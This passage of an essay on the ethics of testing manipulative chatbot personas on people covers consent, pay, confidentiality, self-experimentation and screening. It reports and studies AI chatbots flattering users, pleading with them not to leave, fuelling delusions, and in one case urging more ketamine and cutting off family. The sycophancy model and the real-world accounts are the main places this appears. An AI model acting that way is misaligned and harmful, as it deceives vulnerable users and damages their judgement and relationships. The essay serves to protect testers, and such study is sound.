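Identity destabilization meets none of the conditions. It is lasting by definition. Therapists might borrow methods from the treatment of dissociation or from work with former cult members, but nobody has shown that these would help. Nobody knows how much conversation causes it, who is most susceptible or how many people recover. A board should therefore refuse a study that sets out to cause it.

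Milder changes, such as the passing shift in how people see themselves that Kim and colleagues measured in South Korean volunteers, might prove to be brief and well enough understood. But nobody knows when a passing shift becomes a lasting one. Researchers who run challenge trials handle a similar uncertainty by starting with a small dose in a few people and raising it only if they recover. Chatbot researchers could treat conversation time the same way, starting with short sessions and waiting for a follow-up some months later before trying longer ones. They would also need evidence from people who already use chatbots, comparable to what was known about COVID-19.

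### Do boards protect people too much or too little?

Trauma researchers have good evidence that review boards can be too cautious, for example when they treat a questionnaire about sexual assault as dangerous. Tens of thousands of participants have mostly tolerated this kind of distress well. Under the Belmont Report, boards should also consider the benefits that society loses when research does not happen. If a board blocks a half-hour test of a warning message because chatbots sound frightening, millions of users may keep using a product without an effective warning.

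The opposite criticism is that boards miss serious and lasting harm. At Stanford, the committee considered fire safety but did not foresee what the guards would do. Boards judge a written plan, and for riskier studies American rules generally require them to review the research again at least once a year. A yearly review would not have helped at Stanford, where the experiment went wrong in two days. Boards also depend on researchers to discover any later harm, so they are unlikely to learn of it if researchers stop measuring when the session ends.

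Both criticisms are probably right, because boards can easily mistake an alarming subject for a dangerous study. Questions about rape sound worse than a month of chatting with a cheerful AI companion, but the questions end after half an hour, while the companion may send affectionate messages every night. Boards would do better to focus less on how upsetting the material sounds and more on how long the exposure lasts, whether participants can really stop, and whether anyone will check on them months later.

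## Consent to a test that may change one's judgement

A board's approval only allows researchers to ask for volunteers. Each tester still has to consent, and her consent is valid only if she has the relevant information, understands it, chooses freely and has the mental capacity to decide. HHS's *Informed Consent FAQs* describe consent as an ongoing process, so these conditions have to hold throughout a study. Researchers can't assume they will when testing a chatbot that may change how people judge it or themselves.

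### What a tester can know beforehand

The Code of Federal Regulations requires researchers to describe any reasonably foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, to state that there may be currently unforeseeable ones. A consent form for an established drug can give the share of patients who felt sick, but nobody has comparable figures for a new companion persona. If 20 earlier testers had come to no harm, "no known risks" would be accurate but misleading, because serious harm can easily go undetected in so small a group. A better form would give the number of earlier testers and explain why their results are only weak evidence of safety.

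Warning testers may bias the results. A tester who knows that a persona flatters people may discount its compliments, although it is uncertain how much this knowledge protects anyone. Researchers can limit the problem by giving all testers the same warning and randomly assigning each to one of two personas. A difference between the groups would still suggest that the persona had an effect, though it might understate the effect on users who had no warning. If the warning would make this comparison useless, researchers should follow people who already use such products rather than omit the warning.

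It is harder to ensure that testers understand a risk than to inform them of it. A tester can understand the sentence "some people become attached" without knowing what the attachment would be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and, hypothetically, becoming a vampire. Paul argues that people can't rationally choose such an experience by imagining how much they would like the result, though they can choose it to find out what the result is like.

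Critics reply that people can learn a good deal from others who have already had the experience. That works fairly well for parenthood, but less well for a persona that may persuade people. Those it has persuaded will recommend it whether or not it was good for them, much as everyone who has become a vampire in Paul's thought experiment is delighted with the change.

Researchers could run a short trial session and then ask for consent again, so that the tester has some experience to judge by. The trial would reveal immediate disgust or distress, but probably not an attachment that takes a week to form. They could also ask again later in the test, but by then the persona may have influenced the answer. If a tester says on day eight that she wants to stop, that is still decisive, but if she says she is happy to continue, that tells researchers less than it would have on day one.

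### Pay, employment and pressure from the persona

HHS distinguishes coercion, which involves a threat, from undue influence, which often involves an excessive or inappropriate reward. Employees can be subject to both. They may believe that refusing would affect their promotion, even if no manager would hold it against them. HHS sees essentially the same problem with students, who should have a comparable alternative to taking part in research. A company that asks its engineers to try a manipulative persona should therefore offer other work for the same pay and credit, and should keep their managers from learning who refused.

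HHS used to warn against paying people enough to make them accept risks they would otherwise refuse. It has since deleted that warning and now accepts that people may take part because they are paid for the risk, although review boards still should not treat the money as offsetting it. The change is reasonable because people take dangerous jobs for money, and a low fee would not make a persona any safer.

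Pay that depends on finishing is a bigger problem. HHS recommends spreading payment over a long study, for example by paying after every second session in a series of twelve, because a single payment at the end may discourage people from leaving. A completion bonus would be especially unwise in a test of a companion persona, which may already give the tester reasons to stay.

The persona may plead with a tester who wants to stop. If researchers have instructed it to discourage goodbyes, its pleas act much like the experimenter's prods to continue in Milgram's study. Testers should therefore be able to withdraw without telling the persona.

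### Losing judgement without losing capacity

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divide the capacity to consent into four abilities: understanding information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about it and expressing a choice. If a persona convinced a tester that she had a cosmic mission, she might lack only the second ability. She could explain the risks perfectly, including that the persona flatters people, and still believe it was right about her.

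Smaller changes in judgement are harder to deal with. Suppose Ines, a cautious accountant, agrees to talk to a companion persona for two weeks. Before she starts, she signs an instruction: "If I come to believe that my caution is a mask, stop the test, even if I object." The persona tells her every evening that her caution is a mask. On the ninth day she says that the persona is right, she has never seen herself so clearly, and she wants to finish the test. She is sleeping well and doing her job, and she can explain both the risks and her reasons for continuing.

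The case for obeying the earlier Ines draws on advance directives, in which people state how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to decide. Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a directive keeps its authority even if the person who wrote it now has dementia and seems content. He thought people have an interest in living by their considered values as well as in feeling good.

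Ines's instruction also resembles a Ulysses contract. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder similarly ask doctors in advance to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse at the time. In a British survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), 82% of 565 people with the disorder endorsed the idea, and most of those gave as their reason that illness distorted their thinking. Ines's instruction would be useless if she could cancel it on day nine simply by objecting, because she wrote it for that situation.

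A tester's approval of how she has changed is also weak evidence that the change was good for her. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues that being glad of a choice afterwards does not show that it was right, since the choice may have caused the gladness. A persona that was good at persuading people that their caution hides who they really are would leave them grateful even if the claim was false.

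There are also reasons to respect Ines's later wish to cancel her instruction. Doctors normally follow an advance directive only once a patient has lost capacity. Until then the patient can revoke it, and Ines appears to have capacity. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who criticized Dworkin's argument, pointed out that people write directives without knowing what their later lives will be like or what they will then value. By Paul's reasoning, Ines knew less about the experience when she wrote the instruction than she does now. The persona might even be right about her, and her friends might congratulate her if a therapist had led her to the same conclusion.

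Theories of personal identity don't settle the dispute. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian idealist who will one day inherit land. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise. But if the older man is in some sense a different person, it is just as unclear why the younger man should control the older man's property.

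The earlier Ines is asking for very little. In Dworkin's cases, obeying the directive may mean letting a contented patient die, and a psychiatric Ulysses contract may mean treating someone by force. The earlier Ines only wants the researchers to stop providing the persona. The later Ines can keep her new view of herself and act on it however she likes. Her right to leave the study doesn't include a right to stay in it, and under the Code of Federal Regulations a consent form can set out when researchers will end someone's participation regardless of that person's consent.

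The researchers should therefore continue the test only if both the earlier and the later Ines agree. That way, they don't have to decide which of the two has more authority, or whether she has lost capacity. By the same rule, an earlier instruction from Ines to keep her in the test even if she asked to quit would have no force, because a subject can leave at any time.

This rule has drawbacks. It ends the test just as the test becomes most informative, so the researchers would learn that a tester came to share the persona's view but not what happened next. Ines may miss the persona badly, or go home and recreate it with an ordinary chatbot. A vague instruction, such as "stop if I change", could also end a test over an ordinary change of mind. A tester would do better to name particular beliefs in her own words and choose someone who knows her well enough to notice if they shift.

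When people may lose capacity partway through a study, HHS suggests that researchers consider discussing with them whether to name a representative at the outset who could step in if needed. This advice is meant for conditions such as progressive disorders, where a representative might sensibly agree that the person should continue. A companion persona is not a treatment and may have caused the loss of capacity, so the tester's representative should have the power to withdraw her and arrange help, but not to keep her in the test.

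### What researchers may conceal

Universities commonly restrict deception according to risk. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Informed Consent and Incomplete Disclosure or Deception* and William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* both allow it only in studies with minimal risk. Under University of Arizona guidance (2022), researchers also should not deceive subjects about anything that would affect their willingness to take part.

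In authorized deception, people agree beforehand that researchers will mislead them about the nature or purpose of the study, or withhold information about it. According to Brown University, it is often enough to tell them that researchers will not explain some parts until the study ends.

Shen and colleagues treated their experiment on chatbots with hidden aims as authorized deception. Their consent page told participants that they would be talking to an AI, that some content might include "mild persuasive language" and that "we will not describe all study details up front". Participants therefore knew that some details were being withheld, but not that the chatbot might be working against their interests. This was defensible for a session of about 20 minutes on everyday questions, with a full explanation at the end, but would not be for two weeks with a persona that tries to make people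 dependent on it.

Concealing a hypothesis is different from concealing a serious risk. Suppose researchers expect memory to make testers more attached to a persona, but don't tell them so. A tester who knows that she may become attached has still accepted that risk. But if the researchers conceal that the persona will try to turn her against her friends, she has not accepted the damage it may do, and explaining this afterwards can't supply the missing consent. Even if she agreed to surprises, that agreement doesn't cover such damage, just as a dinner guest who agrees to a surprise menu has not agreed to eat something she is allergic to.

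Patients in placebo-controlled drug trials know that they may receive either the drug or a placebo, but not which. A consent form for testing a persona can make a similar compromise by listing everything troubling the persona might do, such as claiming to have feelings or criticizing the tester's family, without revealing which of these it will do.

### What testers learn in practice

In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) studied how people would like to give and receive warnings about harmful content. They held individual design sessions of about an hour with 15 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, 11 crowdworkers and three employees of crowdsourcing platforms. The tasks included red-teaming, labelling and moderation. Participants proposed their own warnings and criticized mock-ups.

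Many task designers worried that disclosing risks would put workers off, while workers wanted specific warnings so they could decide whether to take part. The study did not measure whether detailed warnings reduce sign-ups, so the designers' fear may be exaggerated. Even if it is justified, people who leave after reading an accurate description would otherwise have agreed to something they didn't want. One designer similarly argued that the description has to be accurate before anyone worries about completing the task.

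A general label such as "sensitive content" would not solve the problem, because participants disagreed about what it meant. One designer took it to mean private information about workers, and another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix. A platform employee suggested giving odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of material. This could work for a fixed set of images, but nobody can calculate such odds for a new persona that responds to what the tester confides in it.

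Workers also don't always know their own limits. One had to see a violent fight in a task before realizing that they never wanted to watch anyone get hurt. Another believed that many colleagues ignore warnings because they "just want to do it and collect their money".

Participants disagreed about pay. One worker earned $12.50 an hour, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fair. A designer feared that higher pay would draw sensitive people into harmful tasks "without even looking back", and another suggested not publicizing it, but workers need to know the rate to decide whether to take part. Partial payment for anyone who stops because of the content is a better safeguard, and several workers wanted it. One worker had become stressed by part of a task but felt there was "no option than to complete it". At least one designer was willing to pay for unfinished work and would still use the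 data.

Participants also disagreed about who should help workers afterwards. A platform employee thought platforms should provide a contact, such as a counsellor, and said their own platform had done so for a red-teaming task. One worker dismissed referrals to outside helplines because "obviously nobody's gonna call the number", and thought whoever sets the task should provide the help.

Qian and colleagues recruited most participants through referrals and probably missed workers who had quit because the job harmed them, so their study is better evidence of what people disagree about than of how common each opinion is. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with task designers in universities and companies, reports that they improvise when disclosing risks because policies and platforms rarely support them.

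*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalized groups. It calls informed consent, fair compensation and mental health resources crucial, but does not describe how OpenAI obtains consent, how much it pays or what care it provides. Its examples of what to include in red-teamers' instructions cover the model, its safeguards, the interface, priorities and how to record results, but not the risks to red-teamers. OpenAI may give red-teamers more information privately. Publishing a blank consent form would let outsiders check whether it does, and would reveal little about an unreleased model.

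### Confidentiality agreements

Companies have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as a new way around a model's safeguards. But Pendse and colleagues warn that confidentiality agreements and contract work can make it financially risky for red-teamers to speak openly about their distress. They suggest that emotional experiences may fall outside the agreements, which would allow red-teamers from different companies to meet and discuss how the work affects them.

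Whether a tester may tell her doctor about the test depends on the wording of her contract, which she is in a poor position to interpret when distressed. She may also find it hard to describe her distress without disclosing confidential information. If she says, "It keeps telling me that my husband despises me", she is describing both her own trouble and the behaviour of an unreleased product.

The agreement should name the people a tester can talk to, including any doctor, therapist or lawyer, the ethics board, her fellow testers and at least one person close to her. Someone close to her may notice that she is losing insight before she does. She should also be able to show a clinician her conversations, since her account may leave out how the persona influenced her. The company risks little by allowing this, because clinicians have a duty of confidentiality. It can still forbid her to publish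 the conversations or share them with a competitor.

Testers should see the confidentiality agreement before they consent to the test. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids consent forms that make subjects give up legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence. A company should not put such terms in the confidentiality agreement instead.

### A consent form for two weeks with a companion persona

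Suppose a company wants adults to talk to a companion persona, as themselves, for half an hour a day over two weeks. Under the Code, the form has to begin with the information most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. A signature alone would not be enough, so a researcher should also ask each person to explain in her own words what could go wrong. The form might read:

> You will talk to an AI companion as yourself for up to 30 minutes a day for 14 days. This is research into how the companion affects people. It is not treatment, and we do not expect it to benefit you. The main reason to refuse is that it may harm you, and the harm may last. You may become attached to the companion, sleep badly, come to believe things that are untrue or feel less sure of who you are. There may also be risks nobody has foreseen, and we do not know how likely any of this is. Twenty people have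 used the companion for two weeks without any harm that we noticed, but that is too few to rule out harm to as many as one person in seven. We will tell you if we learn anything that might change your mind about taking part. The companion may flatter you, claim to have feelings, criticize people you love or ask you not to leave. We will not tell you which of these it does until the test is over, but we are not hiding any other risk that we know of. You can stop at any time without giving a reason or telling the companion. We will pay you for every day you take part, including the day you stop, and there is no bonus for finishing. If you work for us, you can choose other work for the same pay, and we will not tell your manager what you decide. We may end the test even if you want to continue. We will end it if you can no longer judge the risks, or if the condition in this instruction from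 you is met: "Stop the test if I come to believe that ______, even if I then object." You can add to the instruction during the test, but you cannot cancel it. We ask you to name someone who knows you well. We will tell them what changes to look for, and they can ask us to end the test, but they cannot make you continue. You will lose access to the companion when the test ends, and you may miss it. We will contact you afterwards on ______. If the test harms you, we will pay for your treatment, even if the problem appears after the test. You can discuss the test with the person you named, other testers, the ethics board and any doctor, therapist or lawyer. You can show them your conversations, but we ask you not to publish them. Two researchers will read your conversations. We will not use them for other research or to train AI models, even with your name removed. If you have a question or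 a complaint, you can contact ______, who does not work for the company.

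## Researchers who test on themselves

A researcher who tests a model's manipulative persona on herself seems to avoid most problems of consent. She knows as much about the risks as anyone, nobody is misleading her, and she can stop when she likes. Scientists have defended centuries of experiments on their own bodies and minds with much the same argument.

### Infection and physiology

In 1984, Barry Marshall, a 32-year-old hospital registrar in Western Australia, drank beef broth containing the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, as Gleed recounts in *Acute gastritis and the Nobel prize*. He and the pathologist Robin Warren thought the bacterium caused ulcers and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Most doctors disagreed, and Marshall had not found an animal that the bacterium made ill. Newsbytes' *The Nobel-winning scientist who made himself sick* quotes him as saying he had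 "few friends" and there was "a lot riding on it". He had an endoscopy before the experiment and another eight days after, when a biopsy showed severe inflammation and the bacterium living in his stomach. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Marshall badly wanted this result, which would normally weaken his testimony, but that mattered less here because his critics could examine the tissue themselves. He proved something fairly narrow, though, since he gave himself gastritis, not an ulcer. *Trusting Your Gut* (ACP Hospitalist, 2022) reports that antibiotics cured him, whereas *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) describes his illness as self-limited. It's impossible to tell from one patient whether he would have recovered without the drugs. When Arthur Morris repeated the experiment in New Zealand in 1987,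 his infection lasted three years.

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote an essay in 1927 called "On Being One's Own Rabbit". According to Australian Book Review, he was testing poison gases on himself at eight, and as an adult he raised his oxygen level so high that he had a seizure and crushed several vertebrae. He ate an ounce of ammonium chloride a day for two or three days to make his blood more acid. A 1931 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past says that he lost seven pounds in three days. He could measure that loss on a set of scales however ill he felt. The report also says that his liver "went very wrong", but that the work helped babies with tetany, a condition that causes muscle spasms.

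Famous cases like these make self-experiments look safer and more fruitful than they were. In 2012 the physician Allen Weisse reviewed 465 of them from the previous two centuries and found eight deaths, according to Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists*. That 1.7% is not a reliable estimate of the risk of dying, because scientists are more likely to publish experiments that worked, and those who died could not publish theirs. Brabin and Brabin, who looked only at infections, note that nobody kept a register of deaths. They count six in 43 experiments before 1874, and their list includes a Paris medical student who killed himself after infecting himself with syphilis. Bencivelli (2026) argues in *Self-Experiment Rebooted* that the mythology of heroic self-experimenters can distort the debate. Some contemporaries were unimpressed. *No Right to Trifle with Human Life*, an editorial note from 1886,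 calls the man who inoculates himself with an unknown disease "a fool, albeit a noble one".

### Experiments on the mind

An experimenter who enjoys the effect of a test has a nonscientific reason to continue. The chemist Humphry Davy began inhaling nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, in 1799. The Public Domain Review's *The Nitrous Oxide Experiments of Humphry Davy* describes how his sessions quickly became more frequent and intense, and he started taking the gas outside the laboratory. He also gave it to friends, including the poet Robert Southey, who told his brother in a letter quoted by the Open University, "I am going for more this evening".

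In the 1840s the French psychiatrist Jacques-Joseph Moreau de Tours took hashish to study madness from the inside. He believed that the drug disordered his thoughts but left him able to observe them. He may have been right, but he was relying on his own judgement to tell whether the drug had impaired it.

Albert Hofmann, the Swiss chemist who first made LSD, deliberately took a quarter of a milligram of it in April 1943. He knew more about the drug than anyone else alive and expected so small a dose to do very little, but it was more than twice what later users would consider an ordinary dose. Before long he could hardly write his notes, and he asked his assistant to cycle home with him. He thought a neighbour was a witch and feared he had gone permanently mad. A doctor found nothing wrong apart from wide pupils, and Hofmann had recovered by the next day.

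The American neuroscientist John Lilly built an isolation tank in 1954 to study how the mind responds to almost no stimulation. The tank alone seems to have done him little harm, but he later combined it with LSD, and in the 1970s he repeatedly injected himself with ketamine. He came to believe that extraterrestrial beings were arranging the coincidences in his life and that intelligent machines threatened humanity. In his autobiography, he describes trying to warn the White House. Lilly was a doctor and knew that ketamine causes strange experiences. But while Hofmann's dose wore off before he had to make another decision about it, Lilly's earlier injections affected his mind as he decided on the next ones.

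*Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg*, a short notice from 1888, describes a Texas physician who shot himself while recording the effects of cocaine on himself. People supposed that the drug had made him manic. Nobody could check this, but keeping notes did not protect him.

### The Nuremberg exception and present rules

The *Nuremberg Code* (1947), ten principles from the judgment against Nazi doctors, seems to make an exception for researchers who test on themselves. Principle 5 forbids any experiment that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

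The exception is limited. The word "perhaps" makes it uncertain, and the other principles still apply. Researchers must have no other way to get the results, avoid unnecessary mental suffering, and keep the risk in proportion to the importance of the problem. A researcher who set out to destabilize her own identity would fail the first requirement if she could learn what she needed from people whom chatbots have already harmed. The exception also mentions only physicians, so it may not cover a software engineer.

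The Nuremberg Code bars experiments that are expected to kill or disable, except "perhaps" those in which the doctors "also serve as subjects". This suggests that a doctor who is willing to die may risk other people's lives too. Annas (2010), in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code*, attributes the exception to the politics of the trial. American army doctors under Walter Reed had knowingly risked lives in their yellow fever experiments in Cuba, and one of them, Jesse Lazear, died after letting an infected mosquito bite him. The prosecution wanted to keep the defendants from citing this work. Annas finds the exception unpersuasive, and rightly, because a doctor's courage does not reduce the danger to anyone else.

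Hospitals and universities now tend to treat researchers who test on themselves like any other subjects. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* (2005) requires board approval before staff enrol in their own projects, partly because people excited about a discovery may overlook its risks. Boston Children's Hospital's *Investigator Self Experimentation* (2020) and UBC's *Human Research Ethics Policy on Investigator Self-Experimentation* (2016) contain similar rules. But in a survey of 37 boards reported in The Oxford Scientist's *The Regulation of Neuro-Hacking*, two-thirds had no guidelines on self-experimentation, although two-thirds would want to review such a study.

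One board recently took the opposite view, deciding that the virologist Beata Halassy's case report needed no ethics review because she had experimented on herself. She had treated her recurrent breast cancer with viruses from her laboratory. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, defend the report's publication but reject a general exemption. They would hold anything presented as research to the usual ethical standards. They would let people take private risks with few restrictions, but only if those people use neither an institution's resources nor other people's help. A company researcher who tests an unreleased persona on herself uses both, so she should seek review.

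### The argument for going first

Lawrence Altman, who wrote a history of self-experimentation, defends it as applying the golden rule. He told a panel at Harvard that a researcher's willingness to go first sets an example and reassures other volunteers, according to Harvard Gazette's *Scientists discuss experiments on self* (2004). Supporters can add that experts understand the risks and are free to refuse them. Pugh and colleagues cite Marshall as an example because he predicted the bacterium's effect better than the doctors who doubted him. Researchers may also notice things that ordinary volunteers would miss. Robert Banzett, who studied breathing partly by experimenting on himself with his board's approval, valued learning what it is like to be a subject.

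Researchers who go first may well be sincere, but their experience may be a poor guide to other people's safety. The historian Susan Reverby, on the same panel, called Altman's principle a "fool's gold rule", because a researcher and a volunteer may differ in what they understand and how much risk they will accept. They may also differ physically. In the 1930s John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie each tried their own polio vaccines without ill effect, but both vaccines later gave some children polio. Daniel Zagury injected himself with an experimental AIDS vaccine in the 1980s. The Daily Herald reports that he soon gave it to a small group of children in Zaire, and that three adults who later received the product died. A happily married developer who sleeps well takes less risk when testing a companion persona than many of its future users will take when using it.

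The claim about free consent is strongest for a lead researcher working alone, and few people test AI models alone. Davis (2003), in *Self-Experimentation*, warns of undue influence when junior investigators take part in their own team's studies. At the Harvard panel, the administrator Sarah Putney said this influence is harder to spot than coercion because it often comes from peers. When a Chinese psychiatrist tested a COVID-19 vaccine on himself for a study published in 2022, 15 psychiatrists on his team took it too. They may all have been glad to, but declining would have been awkward. Two members of the Harvard audience replied that junior staff who want to take part also deserve respect. Elizabeth Hohmann, another panellist, said researchers who want to know how it feels to be a subject can join somebody else's study. AI companies could arrange this by exchanging testers.

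Testing on a single person is most dangerous when that person is unharmed, because others may conclude that the exposure is safe. Brabin and Brabin describe how the French doctor Nicolas Chervin drank the black vomit of a yellow fever patient in 1816 and stayed well. His report led the French Academy to end quarantine laws in 1828. Antoine Clot put pus from a plague patient into cuts in his skin in 1835, also stayed well, and influenced England and Australia to abolish plague quarantines in 1841. Yellow fever spreads through mosquitoes, so Chervin tested the wrong kind of exposure. An engineer who chats to an AI companion for an afternoon and feels fine may be making the same mistake, if the harm comes from weeks of late-night conversation. Even with the right exposure, one unharmed tester rules out only a rate of harm above 95%, at the usual confidence level.

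One harmed tester can be more informative, as Marshall was, but only if the evidence is reliable. *Citizen Health Science* describes measuring changes in oneself as often too challenging, because of the bias people bring to it. It is even harder when the thing being tested alters the tester's judgement. A researcher who becomes convinced that a persona has revealed her true self will record this as a finding, and may record her colleagues' concern as a failure to understand it. Her report is still useful as a description of how the change felt. But to establish that a change took place, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on her later judgement, such as beliefs she wrote down beforehand, the hours she spent talking to the persona, and an independent monitor's observations.

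### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

Researchers might still hope that their knowledge protects them, since they know that chatbots flatter people. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this hope with a mathematical model. Its imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she adjusts her confidence exactly as the laws of probability require. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and she starts undecided, at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

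1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot gives her one piece of information. An impartial reply contains one of the two facts, picked at random. A sycophantic reply contains whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it is false.
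4. The user updates her confidence, and the next round begins.

The probability that a reply is sycophantic is π. The chatbot is not programmed to convince the user of anything, so any delusion develops through the conversation.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each one shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4) toward one side or the other. If she receives 12 more replies on the wrong side than on the right one, she becomes more than 99% sure of a falsehood, because 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy (π). Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot and happened in half of the conversations with a completely sycophantic one. Even when a tenth of replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common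 than with no sycophancy.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts made spirals less frequent but did not prevent them, because a fully sycophantic chatbot can still choose whichever of two true facts agrees with the user. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false view. When the user states that view, the reply supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6², the chance that at least one fact does), compared with 16% (0.4², the chance that both do) when she states the correct view. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the true facts she receives make her surer of it.

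The informed user is closer to an AI researcher. She knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies, but must infer from the conversation how often it is sycophantic (π). This knowledge makes her much less likely than the naive user to spiral catastrophically, but her risk is still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, her risk declines because constant agreement is easy to detect. A chatbot that selects among true facts is more dangerous to her than one that makes things up, probably because selection is harder to notice.

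The paper's title makes the danger to informed users sound greater than it is. If the user is right about how the chatbot works, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The risk to one tester is modest, although Chandra and colleagues point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

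The model also leaves out much of what matters in real conversations. Its user never gets lonely, loses sleep or falls in love, and never phones a friend or looks anything up. Chandra and colleagues treat the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot, but that follows only for people who get all their evidence from the chatbot. Someone who reasons less well but talks to a sceptical relative might resist better.

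For testers, the most useful result is that obvious flattery may be less dangerous than intermittent flattery. A researcher who has instructed a persona to agree with everything will easily discount its praise. She may be less careful with an ordinary assistant that is sycophantic only some of the time. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that leading models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, so ordinary assistants may be near the point where the informed user begins to detect the problem quickly.

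People can also notice sycophancy without distrusting it. In studies that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed it became more sceptical, as the informed user does, while others accepted it or even liked it. One described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

### Accounts from people who knew

In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing whether the company's chatbot LaMDA produced discriminatory language. After long conversations with it, he concluded that it was sentient, and in June 2022 he said so publicly. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the following month. Lemoine understood software and had set out to look for a different problem. He stood by his conclusion, though his religious views may have made him more open to the idea than his colleagues were.

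In January 2023, a writer using the name Blaked published an essay on the forum LessWrong that described his experience as a warning. He wrote that he began with a condescending view of language models and a fair understanding of how they work. Within days he had fallen in love with a character on a chatbot service and was seriously arguing with it about whether keeping it confined was ethical. His knowledge of the software seems to have done little to prepare him for what he would feel.

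Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, neither of them an AI specialist, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed his chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues report that both men continued to spiral into delusion despite their suspicions.

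These four stories show that knowing about the technology, or about its flattery, does not always protect people. They can't show how often such knowledge fails to protect them, because informed users who talk to a chatbot for a month and feel nothing unusual seldom write about it. Brooks's case suggests why suspicion alone may not be enough. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that he had asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether his ideas were real, and each time it reassured him. He began to stop believing in them when he described them to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him they were almost certainly wrong.

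## Screening, monitoring and rules for stopping

Researchers can't rely on a tester to withdraw if the test is impairing her judgement. Before testing begins, they need to decide who may take part, how much exposure each person gets, what staff will check and who can end the test.

Kim and colleagues describe most of these steps for their study, in which volunteers provoked a chatbot into insulting graduates of universities like their own. After 117 people expressed interest, the researchers screened applicants with the Korean version of the Impact of Event Scale-Revised, a questionnaire about PTSD symptoms. They excluded the seven people who reported symptoms on its hyperarousal items, which they describe as covering disturbed sleep, emotional numbness, dissociation and constant watchfulness. They sent these seven people information about counselling.

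The researchers also wanted volunteers whom the stereotype had hurt, so they asked people how uncomfortable it made them. Two of the 20 people they chose gave the highest answer on a four-point scale, and two gave the lowest. One person from each pair was later among the five whose reactions to the task worried the researchers. Four people are too few to prove much, but even a reasonable question about sensitivity may be a poor guide to who will react badly.

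Researchers who study psychedelics screen for medical history as well as current symptoms. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, a study of 16 healthy people, excluded anyone under 25 and anyone who had ever had a psychotic or major mood disorder, or whose parent, sibling or child had. A test of a manipulative persona could reasonably use the same criteria and also exclude people with recent suicidal thoughts. This screening would still have admitted Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness before his delusion.

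Screening also depends on honest answers. An applicant who needs the money may hide a past breakdown, and an engineer may not want her employer to know about one. An outside clinician should therefore do the screening and tell the company only who will take part, so managers can't know whether someone failed or declined.

### The people whom screening leaves out

Excluding the people most at risk protects them during the test but prevents researchers from learning how the model affects them. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week pilot with 125 adults who had at least mild anxiety or depression. The researchers excluded people with recent suicidal thoughts or serious mental illness and people already in psychotherapy. Only 184 of the 3,406 people screened were eligible, although many were ineligible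 for reasons unrelated to risk, such as living in the wrong state. Depression and anxiety scores fell during the pilot, which had no comparison group. Even if the chatbot caused the improvement, the pilot can't show how suicidal people would respond to it.

The evidence for such exclusions is often weak. According to *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis*, researchers exclude people with schizophrenia, psychosis or bipolar disorder from psychedelic trials mainly because of case reports, which can't show how much more likely a bad reaction is in these groups than in others.

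In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its final guidance on psychedelic trials. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Psychedelics*, the FDA advises against unnecessarily excluding people who are meant to receive the treatment later, and warns that the approved use may not cover groups left out of the trials. A company releasing a chatbot faces no such limit, so it can test a persona on resilient adults and then offer it to everyone.

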